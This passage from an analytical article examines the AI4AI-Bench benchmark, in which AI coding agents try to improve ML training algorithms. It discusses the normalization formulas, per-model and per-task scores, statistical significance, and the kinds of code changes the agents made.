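| BTRM | 50 | 74.9 | 100 | x |
| DDPO | −12.76 | 5.84 | 23.23 | x |
| NPO | 0 | 0.887 | 2.08 | x |
| DiGress | ∞ | 65.8 | 0 | −x |
| OWL | ∞ | 53.4 | 1 | −ln x |

In the DPO task, for instance, one submission raised the instruction-following rate from 42.4% to 62.2%. That closes (0.622 − 0.424)/(1 − 0.424) = 34% of the distance to 100%, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.41. A submission whose rate fell to 40.0% got 0.1 × 0.400/0.424 = 0.094.

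A result below the uninformative point scores 0, the same as no model. This happened once in BTRM, where a reward model ranked 38.3% of the answer pairs correctly, worse than guessing.

### Why perplexity needs a logarithm

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so its logarithm is the loss. Halving the perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69, whether perplexity falls from 53.4 to 26.7 or from 20 to 10.

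Without the logarithm, halving the baseline perplexity would cover 51% of the distance to a perplexity of 1, and halving it again would cover only 25%, so early repairs to a badly damaged model would earn most of the credit. With the logarithm, each halving covers 17%. The negative log-likelihood in DiGress is already a logarithm, so φ only reverses its sign.

The best pruning submissions, which retrained the weights that survived, reached a perplexity of 13.0. The natural logarithm of 53.4 is 3.978, that of 13.0 is 2.565, and that of the optimum, 1, is 0. The score is therefore

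0.1 + 0.9 × (3.978 − 2.565) / 3.978 = 0.42

On a plain perplexity scale, the same model would have scored 0.79 instead of 0.42. The logarithmic scale is the better choice here, but such a large difference is a reason not to compare scores across tasks too closely. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units and that they stretch some differences and shrink others. In AI4AI-Bench, a perplexity of 13.0, an average aesthetic score of 12.1 and an instruction-following rate of 62.2% all convert to scores between 0.41 and 0.42, but only the formula makes these three advances equally large.

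### Optima that no model can reach

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicts every token in the test articles with certainty. No language model can do this with text it hasn't memorized, because writers have choices about what comes next.

A more realistic target for a pruned model is the model before pruning. Pruning research, including the paper that introduced SparseGPT, usually gives the intact OPT-6.7B a perplexity of about 10.9 on the same WikiText-2 test. (The number depends on details such as how much preceding text the model sees, so the comparison holds only if AI4AI-Bench measures perplexity in the usual way.) On the published scale the intact model would score just 0.46. If 10.9 replaces 1 as the optimum, the best submissions score

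0.1 + 0.9 × (3.978 − 2.565) / (3.978 − 2.389) = 0.90

The agents did very well on this task. They deleted 70% of a model's weights and then repaired nearly all the damage. A score of 0.90 would reflect that, but the published score of 0.42 suggests that they got about a third of the way. A perplexity of 10.9 isn't a strict limit either, since further training might take the model below it, but it is much closer to what an engineer would want to know.

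Making this substitution in all the pruning results raises the average score over the 290 attempts from 0.166 to 0.200, which increases the average gain over the shipped algorithms by half. The ranking of the six models stays the same, because each model's score rises by between 0.02 and 0.05.

The optimum in DiGress is a negative log-likelihood of 0, which would require the model to give every test molecule a probability of 1. No model can do this for more than one molecule, because probabilities have to add up to 1. With 10,000 different test molecules, the lowest possible average is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. To reach it, a model would have to memorize the test set and give every other molecule a probability of 0, and it would still score only 0.87.

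In NPO, the scale extends past the task's goal. A balanced score of 1 presumably means matching the reference model that never saw the unwanted authors, but the optimum is 2.08, and a score of 1 normalizes to only 0.19. An agent could fully achieve that goal and still appear to have closed less than a tenth of the distance to the optimum.

In DDPO, the optimum is 23.23, even though the aesthetic predictor was trained on human ratings between 1 and 10. This is presumably the highest number the predictor's formula can produce for any input, including inputs that correspond to no picture. Pictures with the highest human rating, 10, would score only 0.32, so to score higher, an agent has to push the predictor's output beyond any rating a person could have given. The scale also extends below the human ratings, since pictures with the lowest rating, 1, would still score 0.074.

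| Task | A very good result | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| RAGEN | Every Sokoban board solved | 1.00 |
| OWL | As good as the model before pruning | 0.46 |
| DDPO | The highest rating a person could give | 0.32 |
| NPO | As if the model had never seen the 20 authors | 0.19 |

Sokoban is the exception, because a small model can learn to solve every board, and several submissions did. A perfect Sokoban result therefore raises an agent's average about ten times as much as complete success at unlearning does (0.9 above the baseline, compared with 0.09).

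Tests of this kind commonly use theoretical optima. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark from Scale Labs in which agents improve 45 pieces of the AI development process. Its scale also runs from a baseline to a theoretical best, which Yi and Gosai say isn't always achievable. In their example, the baseline solves 11% of problems and an agent solves 74%, which closes 71% of the gap. The same result would score 0.74 in AI4AI-Bench.

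### Small penalties and large rewards

A submission can lose at most 0.1 compared with leaving the code alone, but it can gain up to 0.9. An agent that fails completely on nine tasks and achieves a perfect result on the tenth averages 0.1, the same as an agent that returns all ten repositories unchanged.

A research team would find the first agent far more useful, because it could throw away the nine failures and keep the one brilliant algorithm. A company that put every submission straight into use would prefer the second. Both agents have the same average, so the average isn't a reliable measure of how much of the distance an agent has closed.

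The lopsided scale also makes random variation look like progress. In BTRM, one point above the baseline adds 0.036 to the score, while one point below it subtracts only 0.004. An algorithm no better than the shipped one, with results one point above the baseline half the time and one point below it the other half, would average 0.116, above the baseline's score of 0.1. Two attempts by Claude Opus 5 show the same effect with results further apart. Its reward model reached 77.1 at medium reasoning effort and 64.4 at the second-highest effort. These results average 70.8, clearly worse than the baseline of 74.9, but their normalized scores average 0.12, which looks like an improvement.

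Converting an average score into a share of the distance from the baseline to the optimum would be exact only if no result had fallen below the baseline, but readers naturally do it anyway. 机器之心 took the average of 0.196 at the highest reasoning effort to mean that the agents had covered about a tenth of that distance, and Chi and colleagues make the same calculation.

How large is the error? Treated as a distance, the study's overall average of 0.166 comes to about 7%. There are two reasonable ways to do the calculation properly from the published results:

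- If a team would discard every submission that does worse than the shipped algorithm, each of these counts as zero progress. The average share of the distance closed is then about 8%.
- If a loss should count as much as a gain of the same size, results below the baseline get negative values. With attempts that produced no model counted as zero, and no loss allowed to exceed 100%, the average is about 6.5%.

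So the usual reading is roughly right for the study as a whole, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. A few failures can matter more for a single configuration with ten attempts.

The second method is essentially the one Yi and Gosai use in RSI Bench. It sets the baseline at 0 and the optimum at 100, keeps negative scores down to −100, and gives an invalid submission 0. This treats gains and losses alike, but an agent whose new algorithm is slightly worse than the baseline would score higher if its submission were invalid. In AI4AI-Bench, submitting nothing never scores better than submitting a bad model, which is sensible for a score that may one day serve as a training reward.

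### A missing rule for two tasks

The formula for results below the baseline doesn't work for DiGress and OWL. Their uninformative point is infinite, so the fraction becomes infinity divided by infinity. Replacing infinity with larger and larger numbers doesn't help, because the fraction approaches 1 and every result below the baseline gets 0.1, however bad it is.

The published scores follow a different rule:

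score = 0.1 × b / x

The worst molecule generator had a negative log-likelihood of 69.9, for which the rule gives the published score of 0.1 × 65.8/69.9 = 0.094. Only one pruned model did worse than the baseline. Its perplexity was 54.0, and the rule again gives the published score, 0.099, whereas a version with logarithms would have given 0.100. The scoring program presumably handles these two tasks as a special case that the printed formula leaves out.

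The rule is reasonable. It gives 0.1 at the baseline and falls towards 0 as the model gets worse, as the printed formula would with φ(x) = 1/x. It makes almost no practical difference, because it applies to only about 13 of the 290 attempts and none of them loses more than 0.006.

The infinite value is a questionable choice. A language model that assigns equal probability to every token has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 for OPT. Perplexity becomes infinite only when a model assigns zero probability to a token that then appears, which is worse than treating all tokens as equally likely. With 50,000 as the uninformative point, the printed formula would work in OWL without a special rule.

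### What fixed reference points are good for

Other benchmarks have solved the problem of unequal metrics differently, and the comparison is mostly favourable to AI4AI-Bench.

*FML-bench* (2026), a study of how research agents search for better code, divides the gain over the baseline by the full range from the worst possible value to the best. Any result below the baseline counts as 0. The improvement from 42.4% to 62.2% in the DPO task would score 0.198 there. The drawback is that the highest possible score depends on how good the baseline is. A perfect result would score only 0.314 in Model Soup, where the baseline is 68.6%, but 0.873 in OpenR1. AI4AI-Bench gives both a maximum of 1. *FML-bench* also reports how often each agent beats each of the others on the same task. Stretching or squeezing the metric doesn't change that number, so it avoids the problem with units, but it ignores how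 large the difference was.

AIRS-Bench, another test of research agents, comes closest to solving the problem of unreachable optima. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a score of 1 represents the best result published when the benchmark came out, so someone has already reached it. The scale also uses a logarithm of the distance to the theoretical optimum, so cutting an error rate from 10% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Each percentage point therefore counts for more near the optimum, where progress is usually harder. AI4AI-Bench gives a percentage point the same value anywhere above the baseline.

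A score of 0 in AIRS-Bench stands for the worst result from any tested agent, so adding a worse agent moves the zero point and changes all the other agents' scores. The best published result can also become outdated within months. The three fixed points in AI4AI-Bench do not depend on other agents or the literature, so anyone can test a new model with the released evaluators and compare its scores directly with those from August 2026.

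Within a single task, any result above the uninformative point always scores higher than a worse one, and a score above 0.1 always means that the submission beat the shipped algorithm in that run. These comparisons don't depend on where Chi and colleagues placed the optimum, but the averages do. A difference of a few hundredths between two averages can come from a single task.

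## What the 29 configurations scored

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.250, of the six models that Chi and colleagues tested. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The OpenAI models ran in Codex, and the other three ran in Claude Code.

Codex offers six levels of reasoning effort, called none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Claude Code offers all but the lowest. Kimi K3 ran only at max and the other models ran at every level their harness offers, which makes 29 configurations. Each configuration attempted each of the ten tasks once.

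| Model | Configurations | Average score | Worst and best configuration | Median cost of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.190, 0.288 | $181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.191 | 0.126, 0.245 | $434 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.174 | – | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.145 | 0.099, 0.216 | $98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 0.135 | 0.065, 0.228 | $129 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 0.117 | 0.079, 0.147 | $48 |

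All six models average more than 0.1, the score of the shipped algorithms, but 124 of the 290 attempts (43%) scored less than that. Those attempts produced a worse model than the original code does, or no model at all. The averages stay above 0.1 because scores can rise much further above it than they can fall below it. Four configurations still averaged less than 0.1: Sonnet 5 at low effort, Terra at none, and Luna at none and low.

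The costs in the table cover API calls during exploration, the four hours in which an agent reads, edits and tests the code. They total $5,334 across the study, half of it for Sol. More expensive configurations didn't necessarily rank higher. Sol at max effort cost $626 and scored 0.245, while Opus 5 at medium effort cost $166 and scored 0.288. Kimi K3 came third at about $3 per task.

Each attempt also takes computing time, with four hours for exploration and up to twelve for the clean rerun of the submitted code, so 290 attempts could take up to 4,640 hours on a B300. That is probably why each configuration got only one attempt per task. With only one attempt, the ranking is much less certain than scores given to three decimal places make it look.

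### Nineteen attempts without a model

Of the 19 attempts that scored zero for lack of a usable model, eight produced no usable patch (the file containing the agent's code changes) in the four hours allowed. In four of those eight, the agent quit early and left an empty workspace. In the other 11 attempts, the agent submitted a complete patch and the rerun started, but it produced nothing the evaluator could accept, usually because the code never saved a complete model to disk.

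Saving a model correctly can be tricky because training programs for large models often store the weights in several pieces. The instructions for the Sokoban task warn that the pieces don't count until the code merges them into one model. Six of the 19 failures happened on that task. Terra and Luna had eight failures each, Sol had two and Sonnet 5 had one. Twelve of the 19 occurred at the two lowest effort levels. Terra at the lowest level spent $4 on all ten tasks and failed to produce a model in four of them.

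These failures partly reflect an agent's reliability, but reveal little about its ability to design algorithms. If each of the 19 had scored 0.1, as unchanged code would, the study's average would rise only from 0.166 to 0.172. The lower rankings would change more, with Terra rising to 0.148, just ahead of Sonnet 5 at 0.147.

Two more attempts produced a working model but scored zero. One was the Mistral reward model that ranked answers worse than guessing. The other was the Sokoban model from Sonnet 5 at medium effort, which solved none of the 512 boards, although the starting model solves 60.

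### Two tasks carry the average

Averaging the published scores by task gives a very uneven picture. (The third column leaves out eight results that equal the baseline at the published precision.)

| Task | Average score | Attempts above the baseline, of 29 | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEN (Sokoban) | 0.338 | 17 | 17.0% | 100% |
| OWL (pruning) | 0.325 | 27 | 53.4 | 13.0 |
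| DPO (preferences) | 0.187 | 22 | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| DDPO (pictures) | 0.171 | 17 | 5.84 | 17.7 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 0.151 | 24 | 0.887 | 1.03 |
| Model Soup (averaging) | 0.121 | 28 | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| BTRM (reward model) | 0.097 | 8 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| OpenR1 (fine-tuning) | 0.091 | 2 | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| DiGress (molecules) | 0.089 | 11 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| OPD (distillation) | 0.086 | 5 | 43.6% | 44.9% |

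The average score is about 0.33 across Sokoban and pruning, and 0.12 across the other eight tasks. Sokoban and pruning account for 71% of the net gain over 0.1, summed across all 290 attempts.

Pruning gave consistent gains. Of the 29 attempts, 24 more than halved the perplexity, and all five by Opus 5 ended between 13.0 and 13.4, close to the perplexity of the model before pruning. Sokoban results depended on whether an attempt found a method that works. Nine attempts solved more than half of the boards, and no other attempt solved more than 27%. The median score was 0.37 for pruning and 0.14 for Sokoban. Those nine successful Sokoban attempts are 3% of all attempts in the study but account for 39% of its net gain. The six configurations with the highest overall averages are also the six that did best on Sokoban, where five solved every board and Terra at max effort solved all but one.

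Opus 5 had the two best results on the DPO task, with 62.2% of prompts correct at medium effort and 61.5% at high effort. But Luna, which came last overall in the study, reached 56.4% at its second-highest effort level, more than any attempt by Sol, Terra or Sonnet 5.

Opus 5 far outscores the other models on the picture task, averaging 0.436 over five attempts, compared with 0.116 over their 24 attempts. Three of its results (12.1, 14.4 and 17.7) are above 10, the top of the human rating scale, so they may be partly due to flaws in the aesthetic predictor.

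The average score for unlearning was low, but five attempts, four by Opus 5 and one by Sol, exceeded the task's goal of a balanced score of 1, and another seven came within 0.02 of it. In Model Soup, every attempt that produced a model beat the plain average slightly. Seventeen of the 28 scored exactly 69.4%, so many agents probably found the same or nearly the same mixture.

The last four tasks in the table average less than 0.1, and they contain 85 of the 124 attempts that scored below the shipped algorithm. Attempts that produced no model explain only part of this. Without them, the averages are 0.095 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.100 for distillation and 0.103 for molecules, so the typical submission did about as well as the shipped algorithm.

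One reason may be the proxy metric, a measurement that takes little compute and that an agent can check as often as it likes during exploration. In the distillation task, it is the student model's score on MATH-500, a different set of mathematics questions, with a length limit for each answer less than half that of the final test. In the molecule task, it measures whether generated molecules are chemically valid, different from one another and new, while the final metric is the likelihood of real molecules. The repository also computes a likelihood on validation data, which an attentive agent could have used as a better guide. An agent that trusts the proxy on these tasks can easily pick a change that makes the final result worse.

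But the reward-model task doesn't fit this explanation. Its proxy consists of 512 of the 2,985 answer pairs used for the final score, and 20 of the 29 attempts still ended below the baseline. For supervised fine-tuning, a simpler explanation seems likely. The starting model had already been trained on plenty of code, so 8,005 more examples may not improve it much, whatever the loss function.

### The ranking without Sokoban

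An attempt that solves Sokoban raises a configuration's average by 0.08 to 0.09 over one that stays near the baseline. The gap between the first and second models is only 0.06, so it matters a lot which attempts happened to find a working method. The next table recalculates the averages in three ways. The "low to max" column drops the lowest effort level, which only the OpenAI models had to use and which lowers their published averages.

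| Model | Published | Low to max only | Without Sokoban | Max effort only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.148 | 0.245 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.139 |

Most places in the ranking change depending on which tasks and effort levels are counted. Kimi K3 passes Sol when Sokoban is left out. Terra passes Sonnet 5 when the lowest effort level is left out, but falls to last place when Sokoban is left out. At max effort, the only level at which all six models ran, Sol and Terra finish ahead of Opus 5 because they solved Sokoban and Opus 5 didn't.

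Opus 5 still has the best claim to first place. It leads no matter which single task is removed, and without Sokoban its five configurations take the top five places among all 29. Removing Sokoban also puts Opus 5 ahead of Sol at all five effort levels that both models used. With Sokoban included, it trails Sol only at xhigh and max.

The size of Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 depends on how the pictures' aesthetic scores are counted. If those scores are capped at 10, Opus 5 averages 0.188 without Sokoban and Kimi K3 averages 0.180. That is practically a tie, since there is only one Kimi configuration to compare.

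The order among Opus 5's own effort levels is weaker still:

| Opus 5 at | Boards solved | Published average | Without Sokoban | Also with pictures capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 100% | 0.272 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| medium | 100% | 0.288 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| high | 100% | 0.278 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| xhigh | 21.1% | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| max | 23.4% | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.187 |

Without Sokoban, max effort rises from fourth place to first and medium drops to second. The cap on the pictures puts medium back on top. If the attempt at max effort had solved Sokoban as those at the three lower levels did, its published average would have been 0.308, the highest in the study. Opus 5 probably chose an unlucky approach at the two highest levels, since it is hard to believe that thinking longer makes it worse at this task. A second attempt at each level might well have produced a different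 order.

The 0.288 is also the highest of 29 noisy averages, so it probably reflects some luck. Rerunning that configuration on the same ten tasks would probably give a somewhat lower score.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Some of the uncertainty can be calculated, because the final tests have known sizes. If a model solves a share p of n test items, the standard error of that share, roughly the typical amount by which it would vary from one set of items to another, is

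√( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error of the Sokoban baseline is √(0.170 × 0.830 / 512) = 0.0166, or 1.66 percentage points, which is eight or nine of the 512 boards. A submission's result has a similar error, so the difference between the two has an error of about 1.66 × √2 = 2.3 points. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference is clear if it is at least twice its error, so here it must be at least 4.7 points.

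The baseline solved 17.0% of the boards. Kimi K3's model solved 18.6%, Terra's at medium effort 18.4%, and Opus 5's at xhigh effort 21.1%. All three count as improvements, but none is clearly better than the baseline. Opus 5's model at max effort solved 23.4%, which is clearly better than the baseline but not clearly better than the 21.1% at xhigh effort.

The coding test has 175 problems with ten programs for each, so the error depends on how much the ten programs differ. The baseline's error would be 0.8 points if all 1,750 programs were independent, and 2.5 points if the ten for each problem always passed or failed together, which would leave only 175 independent results. The error is probably closer to 2.5 points, because the evaluator uses a sampling setting that makes a model's answers to the same problem very similar. The same reasoning applies to the distillation task, which has 60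 competition questions with 32 attempts at each.

| Task | Items in the final test | Clear difference, in points | Clearly better than the baseline | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEN | 512 boards | 4.7 | 14 | 4 |
| DPO | 413 prompts | 6.9 | 10 | 0 |
| BTRM | 2,985 pairs | 2.2 | 0 | 8 |
| OpenR1 | 175 problems | 2.3 to 7.1 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| OPD | 60 questions | 3.2 to 18 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

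The last two columns count attempts that produced a model. The thresholds are somewhat cautious because they treat the two models as if they were tested on different items. Both were tested on the same items, which makes a comparison more precise. The best reward model, by Opus 5 at medium effort, is almost exactly at the threshold, so one could reasonably count it as an improvement.

For supervised fine-tuning, chance could explain both of the results above the baseline. The better one, 13.8% against 12.7%, is about two extra problems out of 175. In the distillation task, the best submission is 1.3 points above the baseline, which is less than one question is worth. The worst submission scored 39.2%, 4.4 points below the baseline. It came from Opus 5 at max effort, the strongest model with the most thinking time, and may have actually made training worse.

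In the DPO task, 12 of the 22 apparent improvements are small enough that they could come from the choice of test items, but the best ones are far outside that margin of error. The 0.7-point gap between Opus 5's two best attempts is too small to show which is better. The large Sokoban gains and the drop in perplexity from 53.4 to between 13 and 20 are also much too big to come from the choice of test items.

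The molecule score isn't a simple proportion from which to calculate an error, but Vignac and colleagues reported an error of ±1.5 for their original model's likelihood. If results in AI4AI-Bench vary by a similar amount, even the best submission, at 63.7, isn't clearly better than the baseline of 65.8.

All of this covers only randomness in the test. Training is random too, so the same code can produce a better or worse model on another run. The Sokoban instructions tell agents not to treat one training run as a full estimate of the noise, but the published results include only one per submission. The evaluator also scores the last three checkpoints of each training run and keeps the best, which adds a little more randomness to the results.

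An agent might also make different choices if given the same repository again, and on Sokoban that seems to matter more than anything the formula can capture. In RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai address these problems by giving each model three attempts at every task and rerunning each baseline to see how much it varies.

### Newer models

All six models now have successors. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November. Its October article *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* mentions GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published AI4AI-Bench scores for any of them. The August study also tested no Google models, although versions of Gemini 4 took the top three places in the general ranking that IT之家 reported, based on users' blind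 votes.

The newer models would probably score higher. On RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai found that GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap between the baselines and the theoretical best, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier, closed 24.9%.

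## What the agents changed in the code

A score above 0.1 means that an agent's code produced a better model than the shipped algorithm did. The agent may have designed a better algorithm, or it may have run the old one for longer. To tell these cases apart, Chi and colleagues had a language model read every patch and sort its changes into eight families. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

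| Side | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Training length and how often the program saves | Training on Sokoban for ten hours instead of 46 minutes |
| Run | Hyperparameters | Halving the learning rate |
| Run | Choice of checkpoint | Keeping the copy with the best validation result |
| Run | Trainable capacity | Giving the picture model a larger adapter |
| Learning | Loss | Adding a penalty for forgetting |
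| Learning | Supervision | Adding a teacher model where there was none |
| Learning | Update rule | Replacing GRPO with another algorithm |
| Learning | Training data | Generating new examples |

The average patch belongs to 3.13 families, because an agent that changes the loss usually has to adjust a hyperparameter as well. The number of patches with any learning-side change is more useful than this average.

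The classification covers 280 submissions, every attempt except the ten by Kimi K3. Seventeen had no change that fitted any family. These probably include the eight attempts that ended without a usable patch. The published averages support this, because they imply that the 17 had a mean score of about 0.056. If eight scored zero and the other nine were unchanged repositories scoring 0.1, the mean would be 0.053.

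Of the remaining 263 submissions, 141 (54%) changed only how the training runs, and 122 (46%) changed how the model learns. Among the changes to learning that Chi and colleagues single out, the most common was to the loss (87 submissions), followed by the supervision (66) and the data (21).

On the run side, 253 of the 263 submissions changed the length of training or the saving of checkpoints. This is weak evidence of what agents prefer, because the instructions practically require such changes. The Sokoban instructions require submissions to make real use of the twelve-hour rerun and not to stop early because of a short fixed limit. About 70% of the instruction text is the same in all ten tasks, so agents on the other tasks presumably read something similar. The Sokoban instructions also describe GRPO as a reference method that agents don't have to keep, so the agents that left the learning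 side alone weren't following a rule.

Chi and colleagues report no comparison of the language model's labels with human ones, so its error rate on borderline cases is unknown. The labels also don't measure novelty, so an agent that replaces GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, counts as changing the update rule just as much as an agent that invents a new one. The 122 submissions are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many agents designed an algorithm than to an exact count.

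### Why learning-side changes scored higher

The 122 submissions with a learning-side change averaged 0.226, and the 141 without one averaged 0.126. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance if the submissions are independent. Chi and colleagues conclude that changing the algorithm is what closes the distance to the optimum, and that most agents never try it.

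Sokoban accounts for a lot of this gap. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so the gap shrinks to 0.054. The averages with and without Sokoban, together with the published Sokoban scores, imply that roughly 20 of the 28 Sokoban submissions included a learning-side change, compared with a little over 40% of the submissions to the other tasks. (The 20 could be off by several because the averages are rounded.) Sokoban also has the highest average score of any task, so the gap between the two groups partly reflects differences between tasks.

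The same could be true of pruning, the other task with high scores. If 21 of the 28 pruning submissions changed the learning side, and the change made no difference to the score on any task, the uneven mix of tasks would still produce a gap of about 0.03. That is more than half of the 0.054 gap that remains without Sokoban. The real split may be different, but a fair comparison would have to be made separately for each task.

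Chi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models also make learning-side changes more often, and that their comparison isn't a randomized experiment. When they compared attempts within each model, the gap appeared in four of the five. Model strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though attempts by a single model still differ in task and reasoning effort.

The standard error is probably too small as well, because the 263 submissions come from only five models working on ten tasks, and agents often had the same idea. For instance, seventeen of the averaged image classifiers had the same accuracy to three decimals. If the true error were twice as large, the full gap would still be more than twice its error, but the smaller gap without Sokoban would be much less certain.

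Failed reruns explain less of the gap. Even if all 11 patches that ran but produced no usable model had made only run-side changes, excluding them would raise the run-side average from 0.126 to 0.137, closing only about a tenth of the gap.

Learning-side changes probably did help, because adjusting the learning rate is unlikely to bring a pruned model's perplexity from 53 to 13, or a Sokoban model from 17% to 100%. But an agent that would otherwise have tuned hyperparameters shouldn't expect to gain 0.1 by rewriting the loss instead.

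### What more reasoning effort changes

From the lowest to the highest level of reasoning effort, the share of submissions with a learning-side change rises from 8% to 64%, and the average score rises from 0.094 to 0.196. In Codex, the median number of evaluations during the four hours rises from 4 to 16, the number of edited lines from 18 to 246, and the output from 11,000 to 109,000 tokens. The median cost per task rises from $1.69 to $34.60.

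Chi and colleagues argue that an agent that thinks more has more "nerve", meaning it is more willing to attempt a change to the algorithm, but that its attempts are no better. 机器之心 repeats this interpretation in its launch article.

Comparing 8% with 64% exaggerates the effect of effort. Only Codex offers the lowest effort level, so the 8% covers just the three OpenAI models, while the 64% also includes the two Claude models. The 8% is also almost certainly just two submissions out of 25. Starting from low effort, which all five models used, the share rises from 39% to 64%.

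The next table also shows the average scores at each level, recalculated from the published results. Kimi K3 is left out because it ran at only one level.

| Effort | Learning-side share | Five models | Five models without Sokoban | Codex | Codex without Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8% | – | – | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| low | 39% | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| medium | 33% | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
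| high | 49% | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.137 |
| xhigh | 65% | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| max | 64% | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.204 | 0.153 |

Scores barely rise as agents make more of the bolder, learning-side changes. Between medium and xhigh effort, the share of these changes roughly doubles, from 33% to 65%, while the five models' average score goes from 0.160 to 0.163. The pattern is similar without Sokoban, where a single lucky idea can add 0.09.

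A rough calculation supports this. If a learning-side change really adds the full 0.100 to a score, raising the share of such changes by 56 percentage points would add 0.56 × 0.100 = 0.056 to the average. The average actually rises by 0.102 between the lowest and highest levels, so even under this generous assumption, more frequent learning-side changes explain only about half of the rise.

Chi and colleagues also point out that the Codex average rises with each increase in effort, from 0.094 to 0.204. Without Sokoban, the gain is half as large, from 0.097 to 0.153, and the average dips slightly at high and max effort. Some of this smaller gain comes from agents finishing more often at higher effort, since 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no model were at the two lowest levels. If each failed attempt counts as 0.1, the score for unchanged code, the Codex average without Sokoban rises from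 0.115 to 0.153.

More effort seems to help, but not by much beyond medium. The study can't separate the possible reasons. An agent that tests 16 candidates will usually find a better one than an agent that tests four, even if both make equally bold changes.

### Repairing a pruned model

Chi and colleagues describe three of the learning-side rewrites in detail. One of them is for OWL, the pruning task. The shipped program scores the weights of OPT-6.7B, deletes 70% of them in one pass and stops, which leaves the perplexity at 53.4. One agent replaced this with three stages:

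1. A different rule chooses which weights to delete and also adjusts the ones that survive.
2. Each layer of the pruned model learns to imitate the corresponding layer of the intact model.
3. The whole pruned model learns to imitate the intact model's predictions, for 666 steps.

The last two stages are distillation, with the intact model as the teacher. In the usual form of layer-by-layer distillation, the program feeds both versions of a layer the same input X and minimizes the squared difference between their outputs:

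loss = ‖f_pruned(X) − f_intact(X)‖²

This needs no labelled data, only ordinary text to run through the model, and it repairs each layer close to where the damage occurred. Small remaining errors can add up over the 32 layers, so it makes sense to train the whole model afterwards. A mask presumably keeps the deleted weights at zero during that last stage, because training would otherwise bring them back and break the requirement that 70% of the model's weights be zero.

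The result was a perplexity just over 13. The agent's first attempt had reached 572, more than ten times worse than the shipped program. The agent kept its new rule for choosing weights and traced the problem to a bug. Before pruning, its program ran sample text through the whole model to decide how many weights each layer should lose. Each layer's output overwrote the memory that had held the input to layer 0, the first layer. When the program later pruned layer 0, it measured the importance of that layer's weights on data from layer 31, the last one.

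The agent was good at debugging but invented little. It seems to have replaced a weaker method with a competent combination of known ones. Retraining is a standard way to repair a pruned network, and the original network is a natural choice of teacher because it is already available. Adjusting the surviving weights also has a well-known precedent in SparseGPT.

Retraining also changes the problem. People use one-shot pruning because it takes little computing time and needs no training. An agent that adds a training run gets a much better model, but it uses computing time that the original code doesn't. The task explicitly allows this, but the argument for studying algorithms was that a better one gets more capability out of the same computing power. A perplexity of 13 after retraining doesn't show that the agent's method would beat the original if both used the same amount of computing power.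 The benchmark gives both the same time limit, but it doesn't correct for how much of that time each uses.

### Finding a better mixture of 72 models

In Model Soup, the shipped program averages the weights of 72 image classifiers, giving each the same share. One agent began by building a faster way to test other mixtures. It packed the relevant weights of all 72 models into one large matrix Θ in the memory of the graphics processor, with one column per model, and kept the test images there too, already preprocessed. A mixture is then a single multiplication,

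θ_mix = Θα

where α is a list of 72 coefficients. One run of the mixed model over the images gives its accuracy. A test took 0.38 seconds this way, compared with about 190 seconds before. In four hours, an agent could test about 76 mixtures with the slow version and almost 38,000 with the fast one.

The agent used this to compare five methods on the 2,000 images of the proxy metric:

| Method | Accuracy on the proxy |
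|---|---|
| Average of all 72 models | 68.80% |
| Best single model | 69.35% |
| Average of the most accurate models | 69.45% |
| Coefficients learned with the cross-entropy loss and Adam | 70.20% |
| Greedy soup | 70.25% |

The difference between the last two is one image out of 2,000. The agent called it a tie, which is right.

All of these methods were already known. The agent replaced the plain average, the simplest method in the literature, with better ones. Wortsman and colleagues describe the plain average, the greedy soup and learned coefficients in the same paper. The latter two were also close in the paper's ImageNet test (81.03% for the greedy soup and 80.89% for one learned coefficient per model).

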